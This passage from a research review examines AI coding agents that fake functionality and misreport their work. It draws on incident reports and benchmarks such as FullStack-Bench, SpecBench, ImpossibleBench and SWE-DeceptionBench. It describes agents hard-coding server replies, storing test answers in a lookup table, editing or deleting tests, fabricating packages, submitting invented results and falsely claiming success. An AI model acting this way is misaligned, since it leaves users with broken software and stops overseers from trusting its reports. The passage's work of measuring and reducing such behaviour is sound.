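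In one of these reports, filed with Anthropic in 2025, the user complained in the title that the agent "replaced working data injection with placeholders". The user had told the agent to keep the existing design of the data-collection code, but the agent rewrote it, and the new code crashed. The agent then explained the crash with a false history of changes to the project, and later wrote that it had tried to blame the user. A model's account of its own motives isn't strong evidence of them, but the evidence for the placeholders and the false history doesn't depend on that account.

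In another report, a user asked an agent to fix a mismatch between data types. The agent made the error go away by commenting out the code that checked the data, so it no longer ran. It left notes saying that someone should finish the work.

Al Hasan and Biswas label 53 of the 547 incidents, or 9.7%, as fabrication, which they define as forging digital evidence, such as terminal logs or data fields, to make a task look complete. They label 86 as "deception", where the agent claimed work it hadn't done, and 50 as "false assurance", where it presented a flawed or unchecked solution as sound. One incident can have several labels. The labels describe what the agents produced and don't imply intent.

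These categories fit faked functionality only loosely, since most of them concern what an agent tells the user about its work. If an agent filled the barber's dashboard with invented bookings, that would probably count as fabrication. If it delivered an app that stored bookings only in the temporary list in the server's memory, and wrote that they were all safely stored, that would count as deception. If it delivered the same app without comment, neither label would clearly apply, although the barber would still lose the bookings.

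The 9.7% is also a share of complaints, not of the apps or features the agents built, and Al Hasan and Biswas warn that they can't estimate how likely a failure is on any given task. They add that issue trackers are biased toward failures that are severe and easy to observe. A deleted database fits that description much better than a convincing fake does.

### False reports of success in 20,574 coding sessions

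Records of ordinary work avoid part of that problem because they include sessions in which nothing went wrong. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code projects. Most of the sessions were chat histories that a tool had saved and developers had published with their code. The rest came from developers who had agreed to have their sessions logged. The sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026, and the agents included Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and Codex.

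The researchers looked for misalignment, defined as a breakdown that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or objects. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and proposed episodes with supporting quotations. It then reviewed its proposals and discarded almost half for lack of evidence. More than a third of the discards were supposed omissions, where the agent might have done the work outside the log. Two people reviewed 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

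GPT-5.4 then sorted the episodes by type, and 22.58% (about 3,640) involved inaccurate self-reporting, where the agent misstates the status of its own work. In one of them, a developer asked the agent to go through a task item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place. In the next message, the developer reported an error when adding an IP address, because the database had no column for it.

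The agent's report was false, but the feature wasn't faked, because the app had tried to use its database, failed, and shown the error. Inaccurate self-reporting also covers uploads, test runs and deployments that an agent wrongly describes as successful. The 22.58% figure therefore doesn't measure how common faked functionality is, and it is a share of episodes, not of sessions. It does show that agents are often wrong when they say a feature works, and that developers have had to find this out for themselves. Among the 1,504 episodes of all types that the developer and agent visibly resolved, the agent corrected itself without being told in only 2.99%.

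Tang and colleagues also report that misalignment of all types became less frequent per user message between February 2025 and April 2026, while inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of what remained. The growing share doesn't necessarily mean that agents got worse at honest reporting, because the number of false reports per message could still have fallen. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per hundred messages while the share of false reports rose from 20% to 25%, false reports would have fallen from 2 to 1.25 per hundred messages.

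Some of the overall increase in the share of false reports may just reflect the growth of command-line sessions in later months. Agents that run from the command line had a higher share of false reports than agents built into code editors (26.66% against 20.36%). When the researchers analyzed the two groups separately, the share of false reports rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

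### The fakes that no one complains about

Suppose the agent delivers the local-storage version of the booking page and reports that bookings are saved. The barber's test booking shows up, so the barber writes, "Great, now add some photos." The session log now contains a false claim, but the study by Tang and colleagues wouldn't record it because the barber didn't object. A week later, the barber may find out that customers' bookings never arrived. Any complaint will be in a new session, and the model that looks for episodes reads each session separately. The barber may also go back to taking bookings by phone without complaining.

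Tang and colleagues say that they leave out problems that never surface in the conversation, and that this affects some types of failure more than others. Faked functionality must be among the worst affected, since a good fake gives the user no reason to object. The people in these logs are also developers who chose to publish their sessions. They can check the code or the database when something seems odd, which most of Replit's customers can't do.

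Complaint counts are therefore a risky way to compare agents or years. Suppose two agents each deliver 100 faked features. The first agent's fakes are clumsy and users notice 60 of them, while the second agent's are convincing and users notice 5. The first agent would look twelve times worse in the logs. Similarly, a fall in complaints about fakes could mean that an agent produces fewer of them or that its fakes have become more convincing.

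The reports are still good evidence that the behavior is real and familiar to people who work with these agents. A company, a university lab and several developers, using different tools, all describe mock data and hidden errors in software that looked finished. Only Replit and DAPLab deliberately looked for failures, and neither has published how many features it checked or how many of the failures were fakes, so no rate can be calculated from their reports. Measuring one would require checking the features that appear to work as carefully as the ones that don't.

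## How many passes survive a look at the database?

*FullStack-Agent*, published in February 2026 by a group based at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, includes a benchmark, FullStack-Bench, that comes close to measuring this. It scores the same test runs twice. The first score counts every test in which the app gave the right result, and the second counts only those where the activity required for that result also appears in the database log. For five existing coding systems, slightly more than half of the passes on server tests did not count toward the stricter score.

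### How the tests and the log check work

FullStack-Bench reuses the 101 requests and 647 interface tests from *WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025). One request is for a skill-sharing platform where people create profiles, search for others by skill and contact them. It specifies the colors but doesn't mention a database, because Lu and colleagues left out technical details to imitate users who aren't programmers.

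A browser agent runs each interface test in at most 15 interactions and returns YES, PARTIAL or NO. PARTIAL counts as half a pass.

FullStack-Bench adds 604 backend tests. For these, an AI judge reads the app's code to find the addresses where the server accepts requests. It then sends requests to them without a browser and decides from the replies whether the function works.

There are also 389 database tests, which check only the database's contents. The judge receives the column names and first five rows of every table and decides whether the database provides a certain kind of data, such as customer bookings.

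The log check uses the database's record of the commands it received during each interface or backend test. The judge reads this record and decides whether it includes the necessary operations, such as a SELECT command to read data or an INSERT to save it. If the action doesn't need the database, the judge is supposed to answer YES. In the stricter score, a test counts as passed only if it also passes this check.

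In the barber's booking app, an honest booking might leave these entries:

```sql
SELECT slot FROM bookings WHERE slot = 'Tuesday 10:00';
INSERT INTO bookings (slot, name, email)
  VALUES ('Tuesday 10:00', 'Ada Park', 'ada@example.com');
```

The log check should catch a server that returns a fixed "confirmed" and one that keeps bookings in a temporary list in its own memory, because neither leaves entries in the log. It would miss the faked email function, because the booking is real and a missing email leaves no trace in the database. It would also miss a server that runs a query, ignores the result and returns a fixed response, since the log records only that the query took place.

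The check can also penalize apps whose functionality is real. If a server loads the shop's opening hours once at startup and then answers from memory, the log shows no read during the test, so the judge may wrongly reject the pass.

### Results for six systems

The researchers ran six systems on the same open-weight model from 2025, Qwen3-Coder-480B. WebGen-Agent, TDDev and Bolt.diy specialize in websites, OpenHands and Qwen-Code are general coding agents, and FullStack-Dev is the researchers' new system. Each pair of numbers in the table shows percent accuracy, first without the log check and then with it. The share of passes lost is the difference between the two numbers divided by the first.

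| System | Interface tests | Passes lost | Backend tests | Passes lost | Database tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGen-Agent | 61.4 → 56.0 | 9% | 67.2 → 39.6 | 41% | 62.0 |
| TDDev | 23.3 → 21.8 | 6% | 41.2 → 10.8 | 74% | 28.5 |
| OpenHands | 45.1 → 40.4 | 10% | 64.9 → 35.8 | 45% | 72.5 |
| Bolt.diy | 22.8 → 20.3 | 11% | 35.9 → 12.7 | 65% | 13.6 |
| Qwen-Code | 39.9 → 36.2 | 9% | 59.3 → 25.8 | 56% | 68.4 |
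| FullStack-Dev | 67.8 → 64.7 | 5% | 83.4 → 77.8 | 7% | 77.9 |

WebGen-Agent passed about 406 of the 604 backend tests, and 239 of those passes survived the log check. Together, the five existing systems lost 54% of their backend passes and 9% of their interface passes in that check.

All five appear to be better at building servers than interfaces without the log check, but it shows that they are worse at servers. On backend tests, the check changes the ranking of the six systems only by swapping TDDev and Bolt.diy at the bottom, but it widens FullStack-Dev's lead over WebGen-Agent from 16.2 points to 38.2. A benchmark that accepts fakes could therefore rank systems correctly and still be badly wrong about how good they are.

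The researchers repeated the comparison with a smaller model from the same family, with 30 billion parameters instead of 480 billion. Its apps failed far more tests outright, but each of the five existing systems lost a smaller share of its backend passes than with the large model. Together, they lost 39% with the small model. With the large model, many more servers gave correct-looking replies, and more of those replies had no database activity behind them. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this is a reason to doubt that greater capability alone will reduce faking. FullStack-Dev did the opposite, losing 15% with the small model and 7% with the large one.

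### Could the graders be wrong?

Four volunteers with computing-related degrees reviewed 200 graded tests of each kind. They found that the evidence supported the grader's result in 90.5% of the interface tests, 94.0% of the backend tests and 97.5% of the database tests. For interface and backend tests, they could see both the test record and the database log, so their agreement is more informative about fakes than the agreement Tran and colleagues measured, where reviewers saw only the app.

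The researchers don't report how many of the graders' errors were wrongly accepted passes and how many were wrongly rejected ones. But the backend result holds up even in the worst case. Suppose all the errors, 6% of backend tests, were honest passes that the log check took away. That would account for about 6 points, while backend accuracy fell by 23 to 34 points in the five existing systems. (This assumes that the graders were about equally reliable for each system.)

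The interface result is much less certain. The log check lowered interface accuracy by only 1.5 to 5.4 points, and the graders were wrong on 9.5% of interface tests. The measured drop could therefore be mostly grading error, or the true drop could be considerably larger.

### Why so few interface passes disappeared

The drop is probably small partly because many of these tests don't involve the database, so it doesn't show that interface tests rarely give false passes. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) divides the 647 tests into functional tests, tests of displayed data and design tests. A design test might check that the background has the requested color, which needs no stored data, so a system can score points on these tests without building anything that works. In that paper's results, a small model trained to build websites scored 21.7% on the design tests and 0.4% on the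 functional ones. The backend tests were written to test the server, so more of them probably involve reading or saving data.

The interface judge is also told three times that an action may not need the database, while the backend judge is told once. Only the backend judge is told to ignore unrelated database operations. Opening a page can trigger several queries before the action being tested. If the booking app reads the list of barbers from the database and then fakes the booking, the log for the test isn't empty, and a lenient judge might accept the booking as real.

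A rough calculation suggests that the lenient instructions matter. Suppose that interface passes that need the database were fake as often as backend passes were, at 54%. Then a 9% loss would mean that only about 17% of the interface passes needed the database:

0.09 / 0.54 ≈ 0.17

That seems low, since by Lu and colleagues' count 40 of the 101 requests involve forms and 29 involve creating, editing or deleting records. The calculation would be wrong if agents faked less of the code for features that appear on the page than for the rest of the server. That is possible, but these results can't show whether it happened.

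### Calling the server directly

More than half of the existing systems' passes on the backend tests had no adequate database activity, even though these tests avoid fakes in the browser by testing the server directly.

A server that returns a fixed answer gives the same reply to a test as to a browser, so the judge answers YES. The judge had read parts of the code to find the server's addresses. Its instructions were to look at the code again after a failed test, in case it had misunderstood the server, but they gave it no reason to do so after a success.

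A longer sequence of requests can expose some of these servers. If the judge makes a booking and then asks for all bookings, a server that returns a fixed answer will probably leave out the new one, but a server that keeps a temporary list in memory will include it. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark for generated servers, sends 24,798 requests across 56 tasks. It checks each server only through its replies, so a server that loses its list on restart could pass unless a test restarts it.

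The researchers also examined a sample of failures by hand, with equal numbers from the six systems. Their percentages fit 300 cases for each kind of test. These were the causes of the backend failures:

| Cause of the backend failure | Share |
|---|---|
| The server gave a plausible reply without using the database | 34.3% |
| The agent had not written the function | 33.3% |
| The server could not connect to the database properly | 19.7% |
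| The server did not start | 12.7% |

The first row is the study's clearest count of faked functionality, because people looked at the cases and described the replies as fake. In the automatic scores for the large model, between 25% and 46% of each system's backend failures were tests that the app had passed before the log check. The average over the six systems is 37%, close to the 34.3% that the researchers found by hand. This suggests that most of the rejected passes really were fakes, but it isn't proof, because the researchers don't state which model's apps they sampled.

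The most common causes of interface failures were features the agent hadn't written (29.7%) and parts of the page that didn't respond (23.7%). None of the nine causes listed was a convincing screen with no data behind it, but a third of the backend failures were fake replies. This supports the suspicion that backend faults look rare in screen-level counts, such as the one by Tran and colleagues, partly because they don't show on the screen.

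The database tests can also miss faked functionality. OpenHands passed 72.5% of them but only 35.8% of the backend tests with the log check. Qwen-Code passed 68.4% and 25.8%, respectively. The test cases differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but both systems seem to have created many of the right tables and then written servers that often didn't use them. Someone who opened the database and saw a "bookings" table with a few sample rows could easily conclude that the app was storing bookings.

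### What reduced the fakes

FullStack-Dev lost only 7% of its backend passes, while the other systems lost 41% to 74% using the same model, so heavy faking wasn't inevitable with that model.

In FullStack-Dev, one agent plans the app, a second writes the server, and a third then writes an interface that uses it. The second and third agents each have a debugging tool. The backend tool starts the server, sends it one request, returns the reply together with the server's own messages, and shuts the server down. The frontend tool has a browser agent try the app while the tool watches for error messages. The researchers removed these parts to see what each contributed:

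| Version of FullStack-Dev | Interface accuracy with log check | Backend accuracy without → with log check | Backend passes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 64.7 | 83.4 → 77.8 | 7% |
| Without separate agents | 62.1 | 78.0 → 61.4 | 21% |
| Without the backend tool | 62.1 | 71.7 → 57.9 | 19% |
| Without the frontend tool | 51.9 | 79.0 → 76.6 | 3% |
| Without either tool | 51.0 | 71.7 → 61.9 | 14% |

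Removing the frontend tool lowered interface accuracy by almost 13 points but didn't increase the share of backend passes lost. An agent that tests its app through a browser can make the screens work much better without reducing faked functionality on the server. The backend tool and the separate agents did help with the server.

The backend tool may help partly because it shuts the server down after each request. If the application keeps a booking only in the server's memory, the booking will be gone when the agent asks for it in the next request. The researchers emphasize efficiency and don't make this argument. Without the tool, the backend agent needed an average of 115.5 steps instead of 74.9.

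The smaller differences in the table could be noise. Removing only the backend tool lowered backend accuracy more than removing both tools did, which makes little sense as a real effect.

Even without either tool, FullStack-Dev lost only 14% of its backend passes, far less than any of the existing systems, so something else must explain most of its advantage. It starts from prepared templates with the database settings supplied, plans the data and the server's functions in detail before coding, and tells the backend agent to put demonstration data into the database. The researchers gave the existing systems a short prompt with the database settings and a few rules, but not the templates or the plans, so the results can't show which part of FullStack-Dev's approach matters most.

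### How far the numbers carry over

The short prompt makes the results hard to apply to ordinary use. In it, the researchers told the existing systems to connect to a specified database, to use it for every data operation, and not to use "hard-coded or mock data". The barber wouldn't write any of this, but the researchers added it because these systems otherwise tended to build only the interface. With a plain request, more of the fakes would probably have been in the browser, and many apps would have had no server to test. The 54% figure therefore describes agents told not to fake the data, and isn't an estimate of how many features fail in the apps people receive.

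The prompt made an exception for strictly static sites, which didn't need a backend. Lu and colleagues classify 20 of the 101 requests as involving static pages, though some of these also involve other features. Other cases are less clear, such as an interface test that asks the browser agent to compare two companies' financial figures on a dashboard. If the figures are an example for visitors to explore, the person who asked for the app might accept having them in the code, though this would break the prompt's rule. The judge has to decide what each action needs, so some of the passes it rejects may not be fakes that would matter to the person who asked for the app.

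The researchers also had an interest in the outcome, since they designed both the benchmark and the system that came first on it. The abstract cites FullStack-Dev's 15.9-point lead over WebGen-Agent on database tests. Its lead over OpenHands, which did better than WebGen-Agent on those tests, was 5.4 points. But WebGen-Agent is the same group's earlier work, so they had little reason to make it look bad. The paper also reports scores with and without the log check throughout, including for a comparison of training data in which the two backend scores moved in opposite directions.

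Newer results suggest that existing systems may have improved. Slides for *FullStack-Agent* from ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, list FullStack-Dev's best backend accuracy as 89.7%, which is 15.7 points above the best earlier method. The earlier method therefore scored 74.0%, compared with 39.6% in February. If both figures include the log check, fakes have become much less common in at least one other system, but the slides don't name the model or give the scores without the check. The comparison must also have changed in some way, because the same subtraction puts the best earlier interface accuracy at 44.4%, down from 56.0% in February.

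Results for stronger models cover only the interface. *WebViSE* (2026) ran the 647 interface tests on websites built by several recent models, without the log check. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8%, with 245 full passes, 245 partial passes and 157 failures. WebGen-Agent scored slightly higher, 61.4%, with a much older model, but the two studies used different set-ups, and WebGen-Agent revises its work after testing it.

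On Vals AI's leaderboard for whole applications, Claude Opus 5 scores 70.41% and Kimi K3 scores 68.50%. Both built their apps with OpenHands, the framework that lost 45% of its backend passes on FullStack-Bench with the 2025 model. The leaderboard doesn't separate passes with database activity from passes without it. The benchmark already gives each agent a real database service, so adding a log check would probably require few changes.

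## Is the agent gaming the test or leaving work unfinished?

In FullStack-Bench, agents faked server functions although their prompt forbade hard-coded and mock data. The counts don't show why. Suppose the server of the barber's app answers every booking with a fixed "confirmed". The agent could have arrived at that line in several ways:

- It was working toward a check that looks for a confirmation.
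- It couldn't get the real booking code to work.
- It had no database password or no network connection.
- It took a vague request to be asking for a demonstration.
- It repeated a habit from tutorials and demo projects, where fixed replies are normal.

The finished code may be identical in all five cases, so reading it won't always settle the matter. Changing one condition at a time can help:

| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if the cause is right |
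|---|---|---|
| Optimizing for a visible test | Hide the test or change what it checks | The fakes disappear or follow the new test |
| Inability | Use a stronger model or an easier task | Fewer fakes |
| Missing access | Supply the password or the connection | The agent builds the real feature |
| Vague request | State what has to be real | The agent builds it or reports that it can't |
| Habits from demo code | Remove the tests, supply access and state the requirement | The fakes remain |

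An agent can fake functionality for several reasons at once. For example, it might fake an email both to pass a test and because it has no mail account for sending a real one.

### Single features and combinations of features

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how far coding agents fit their programs to the tests they can see. Each of the benchmark's 30 tasks is to write a complete program. The reference solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for JSON, a common data format, to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

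Every program has two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests while it works, and each of them covers one feature. For a database program, one visible test joins two tables and another groups rows. The agent never sees the held-out tests, which combine the same features, for example in a query that joins two tables and then groups the result. The specification requires the features to work together, and the reference solutions pass both sets.

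The researchers subtract one pass rate from the other:

Δ = s_val − s_test

Here s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes, s_test is the share of held-out tests it passes, and Δ is s_val − s_test. One generated database program passed all of its visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, so Δ = 1.00 − 0.35 = 0.65, or 65 percentage points.

The experiments consisted of about 2,000 runs with Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode, an open-source coding agent. In each run, a search program prompted the agent repeatedly and chose which version to develop further. Visible scores were close to 100% in most settings, but held-out scores varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between the two scores was about 43 to 48 points with all three search programs.

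Larger programs had larger gaps. The abstract puts the growth at 28 points for every tenfold increase in program size. The main text gives 27 and applies it to the 90th percentile, so the figure describes the worst runs, not typical ones. Size is also a weak predictor, with an R² of 0.21, which means that it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. (The researchers measured strength by scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, which is a crude stand-in for programming skill.)

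In the most striking case, Codex had to write a C compiler, which translates C source code into a program that a machine can run. The agent ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The equivalent for the barber would be a booking page that works only for Ada Park on Tuesday at 10:00.

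Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program discarded it because the lookup table scored higher on the visible tests. A search that selects on visible test scores can therefore keep a fake, whatever led the agent to write it.

### Is a large gap evidence of gaming?

Zhao and colleagues write that a positive Δ "reflects the agent gaming the proxy". That description fits the lookup table but fits the database program much less well. In the database program, the agent had written separate code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and the grouping code couldn't find columns that the join had added. The researchers don't consider this deliberate. They inspected the generated programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features failing to work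 together were much more common.

The barber's app could have the same defect. If bookings and cancellations both change real rows in the database but a canceled slot never becomes free again, the app is poorly engineered rather than faked.

The size of Δ doesn't separate the two, as four programs from the study show:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Δ in points | What the researchers found |
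|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup-table compiler | 97% | 0% | 97 | Stored answers to the visible tests |
| Earlier compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 | A real but incomplete compiler |
| Database program | 100% | 35% | 65 | Features that didn't work together |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 | Accepted invalid programs |

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the last of these, a 186,000-line C compiler, outside the benchmark and under continuous human supervision. Its developers had used a different test suite, so they couldn't have fitted it to SpecBench's visible tests, yet it still had a gap. Nearly all of that gap came from programs containing errors, which a C compiler should reject but this one accepted. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, because the developers had optimized for a suite that contained only valid programs. On that reading, almost any failure to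 meet a requirement that the test suite overlooks would count as reward hacking.

Combined tests are also harder to pass by simple arithmetic. Suppose each feature in a test works with a probability of 0.97, independently of the others. A visible test of one feature passes 97% of the time, and a held-out test of five features passes less often:

0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86

That would produce an 11-point gap without any gaming. But scattered flaws can't explain every gap, because a 45-point gap would require each held-out test to combine more than 20 features. Gaps as large as Claude Code's suggest that the programs lacked a shared structure, and the inspection found this in many of them.

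The visible tests may still have contributed, since an agent that gets feedback one feature at a time may have little reason to build that structure. Zhao and colleagues checked this by adding combined tests to the visible set. The gap for the database program fell from 35 to 9 points, so the agent seems to have been able to do better once the visible tests required it, though that task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about 9 points. The gap for the C compiler grew by 25 points, and several others hardly changed, so in those tasks the difficulty was probably in the work itself.

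Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, objects to counting the whole gap as hacking, and gives a clear example of the problem. An agent has to match six orders with delivery records, and its visible score is the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. In each of three scripted cases, the score is 100% and the agent has really completed half the orders:

- It worked through all six and made mistakes in three.
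- It worked through three and marked all six complete.
- It worked through three and removed the others from the list.

The gap is 50 points in all three cases. To tell them apart, Kezendirane undoes the suspicious action and recalculates the score. The score falls to 50% in the second and third cases but stays at 100% in the first, where there was nothing to undo.

The sizes of the gaps in SpecBench don't apply to the barber's booking app, because none of the SpecBench programs is a web app with an interface, a server and a database, and the barber supplies no tests for the agent to run. The app would probably be among the smaller programs, and Zhao and colleagues put the worst-case gap at 21 points for programs below 10,000 lines. The design of the SpecBench tests is still applicable. A test that books a slot, cancels it and has a second customer book it again checks whether three features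 share the same data, which three separate tests might miss. It would catch both fakes and honest mistakes.

### When an honest pass is impossible

One way to rule out honest mistakes is to make every honest solution fail. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed existing coding tasks so that the tests contradicted the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to return false for 7. The researchers told the agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, so any agent that passed had violated its instructions.

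Of the tasks, 349 were based on real software projects and 103 on programming-contest problems, each in two versions. GPT-5, a model from 2025, passed 76% of the project tasks when one expected result was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of the contest tasks when one expected result was wrong.

Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code to satisfy contradictory checks. In one case, GPT-5 had enough programming skill to create a value that counted as equal to any piece of text, so that a test could compare it with two different words and succeed both times.

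The agents also cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent needs time to understand a difficult project even to cheat on it. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found the opposite with tasks that had honest solutions. Models that almost never took shortcuts on the standard tasks took them more often on harder ones. The findings are compatible because difficulty mainly hinders cheating when no honest solution exists, but also makes the shortcut more attractive when one does.

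It's less certain that all of these passes were attempts to game a test. An agent whose instructions contradict the test has to guess which one the user cares about more. In one case, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following the test by citing compatibility with older software, and Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was an excuse or a misunderstanding.

Generated apps rarely have contradictory tests, and the agent building the app usually can't edit the grader's tests. The closest equivalent to a contradictory test is a request the agent can't fulfill with what it has, such as adding text-message reminders without a phone company account.

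### Looking for cheating in the code

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) used 154 contest problems, most of which had a valid solution. The agent could read and edit the test files, but up to 30% of the test cases were hidden. AI judges read each submission, another check detected changes to the test files, and people reviewed the suspicious cases.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, outright cheating was rare. Codex hard-coded answers in one submission and Claude Code in three. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, never did, but it changed the test program once. Nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid solutions or broke the problem's rules. On those, Codex hard-coded answers in four, Claude Code in three and Gemini CLI in two.

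Because people had reviewed the code, the results also show what a gap between visible and held-out tests consisted of. On the sound problems, nine submissions passed every visible test and then failed at least one hidden test:

| What the code turned out to be | Submissions |
|---|---|
| An honest attempt that was too slow or missed a case | 4 |
| A method that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| Reward hacking | 2 |

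The sample was only nine short programs, but calling every gap reward hacking would have been wrong for at least four of them.

The three partial methods are harder to classify. One example from the study solves small inputs properly but always returns 0 for large ones, because 0 is often correct. For the barber, the equivalent might be a server that reports every weekday morning as free because it usually is. About a fifth of Claude Code's submissions on the sound problems used partial methods, though most of those also failed the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues label these methods misaligned but do not call them reward hacking, since they may be the agent's best effort.

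The researchers also found that Gemini CLI sometimes deleted the test program after its solution had passed, which gained it nothing. They think it had learned in training to clean up its own test files. If so, agents can carry a routine into a setting where it does harm. Under the demo-code explanation, fixed replies and sample data arise in the same way.

Newer models also cheat more often when the tests are faulty. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested eight models from 2026 and found that they cheated in 23.6% of runs on the nine faulty problems, but in close to zero on nine sound ones. The 23.6% overstates how common cheating is among current models, because Gomez had screened 14 models and dropped the six that cheated in fewer than 8% of runs.

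These experiments make it unlikely that agents simply prefer cheating. Most of it occurs where something blocks the honest route.

### What instructions change

If an agent fakes a feature because the request was unclear, a clear rule should stop it. Several of the same studies tried this. The table shows how often agents cheated:

| Agents and task | No rule or a loose one | Stricter rule | Rule plus a way to stop or report |
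|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, contest problems (Zhong and colleagues) | 92% | 1% | Not tested |
| GPT-5, software projects (Zhong and colleagues) | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| Eight models, faulty tests (Gomez) | 23.6% | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus, missing packages (Matter) | 16 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, missing packages (Matter) | 16 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The first row suggests that much of GPT-5's cheating on contest problems came from uncertainty about what the user wanted. On software projects, the stricter rule barely reduced cheating, but it helped to let the agent end the session by flagging the task for a human. That option helped Claude Opus 4.1 much less. In Gomez's experiment, one sentence against cheating lowered the rate only to 16.9%, while a written policy lowered it to 9.7%.

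The last two rows come from Matter's own system, MinimalSetupAgent. Prohibiting replacement packages was less effective on SetupX, which still wrote one in 15 of 24 runs with the rule in its prompt, compared with 16 of 16 without it. When Matter put the same rule in the repository's documentation, 21 of 24 runs ended in fabrication, partly because many agents never opened the file.

Some agents had clearly read the rule, and two of them described what it forbade as part of the job. One quoted the rule, noted that the correct outcome was to report the problem, and then wrote the package anyway. Another called its replacement "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

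A specific rule worked much better than a general one. Matter first borrowed Gomez's general policy against cheating, together with a tool for reporting problems, but Qwen3.5 Plus still fabricated the package in all 16 runs. When Matter added an entry that specifically prohibited stand-ins for unavailable packages, the number fell to two. The reporting tool had no effect because neither model used it.

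Repo2Run's prompt stressed passing the tests, and a reminder repeated that goal after every step. Even with the rule and a reporting tool, 13 of 16 runs ended with a fabricated package. None did after Matter replaced the prompt and removed the reminder. Pressure to pass a test can evidently outweigh a rule, but agents can also fake packages without that pressure. MinimalSetupAgent had done so when it only had to report whether the tests passed.

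If adding a rule makes the agent report a missing package instead of faking the result, the agent must already have been able to recognize the problem, since the rule didn't supply the package. The barber would probably do better with "If you have no mail account, tell me and don't pretend to send emails" than with a general request to be honest, though none of these studies tested this on a web app.

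### False reports under pressure

A faked feature often comes with a claim that it works. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models make such claims after noticing a problem. Some requests included an impossible demand. In one, a team with three days and 20 test accounts wanted proof that its software had no defects.

Each model wrote its reasoning before its answer. The researchers counted a response as deceptive if the model recognized the problem in its reasoning but still presented the demand as achievable in its answer. Across seven models, this happened in 49.9% of responses to neutral requests and 68.5% of responses to requests that included a threat of bad consequences for failure. The models missed the problem and gave a wrong answer in only 2.0% of the neutral cases.

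GPT-5.5's rate rose from 2.5% to 55.0% under pressure, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 3.3% to 1.7%. Under pressure, GPT-5.5 redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open defects serious enough to block the release, and reported that the software met this standard. It didn't clearly say that it had changed the standard. A coding agent could do something similar by calling a booking feature complete because the form displays a confirmation.

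In a separate test with four of the models, adding a short reminder to be honest and permission to refuse lowered the rate on neutral requests from 63.1% to 17.7%.

Since the task stayed the same while the pressure changed, inability can't explain the increase. The evidence is less direct for agents that build apps, because the tests were single written requests and the models couldn't run code to check their claims. The results also depend on reasoning the models wrote in their answers, which may not be what produced those answers. Liu and colleagues explicitly avoid drawing conclusions about intent.

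Agents that do use tools also write justifications for their shortcuts. Thaman tested 13 models on tasks that could be solved honestly and found that they took shortcuts in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. In 72% of the runs with shortcuts, the model's reasoning included an explicit rationale. In one task, an agent had to train a prediction model and report how well it performed. The agent read the program that checked submissions, saw that it never opened the model file, and submitted an empty file with invented results. In its reasoning, the agent described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints".

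In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in data-analysis tasks with planted shortcuts, where seven agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Six of the seven showed awareness of the problem in at least 88% of their examined cheating runs. A rule against such methods lowered the overall rate by only 6.2 points. It is debatable whether some of these shortcuts count as cheating. One was to predict a value from earlier records of the same person or device, which is sensible if the same people and devices will appear again, and agents in the runs without the rule weren't told otherwise.

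*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) gives more evidence of intent, from agents playing games. The stronger evidence is reasoning in which an agent acknowledged a rule before breaking it. Also, once an agent had broken a rule to win, it almost always did so again. That is hard to attribute to chance, but it is weaker evidence of intent because an agent that had misunderstood the rule would also keep breaking it.

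### Which cause fits which fake

The empty model file is unfinished work, and submitting it with invented results also games the check, so an agent can do both at once. The causes can still be matched to particular fakes, with varying confidence.

Lack of access best explains the fabricated packages, and probably the faked emails and payments. Matter's agents fabricated packages they couldn't access but set up the control repository properly. DAPLab's journal app fits this explanation too, since its agent had no access key.

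Optimizing for a visible test best explains lookup tables and edited tests, because they have almost no other use. An agent that builds the barber's app without seeing the test plan can't store the answers, but it may have learned what graders usually look for.

The hard-coded server replies in FullStack-Bench are harder to explain. The agents had a database and a rule against fake data, so neither missing access nor a vague request explains the replies well. Inability doesn't fully explain them either, since the smaller model had a lower share of fake passes. But FullStack-Dev produced far fewer fakes with the same large model, which suggests that the agent would have finished many of the faked features with more support.

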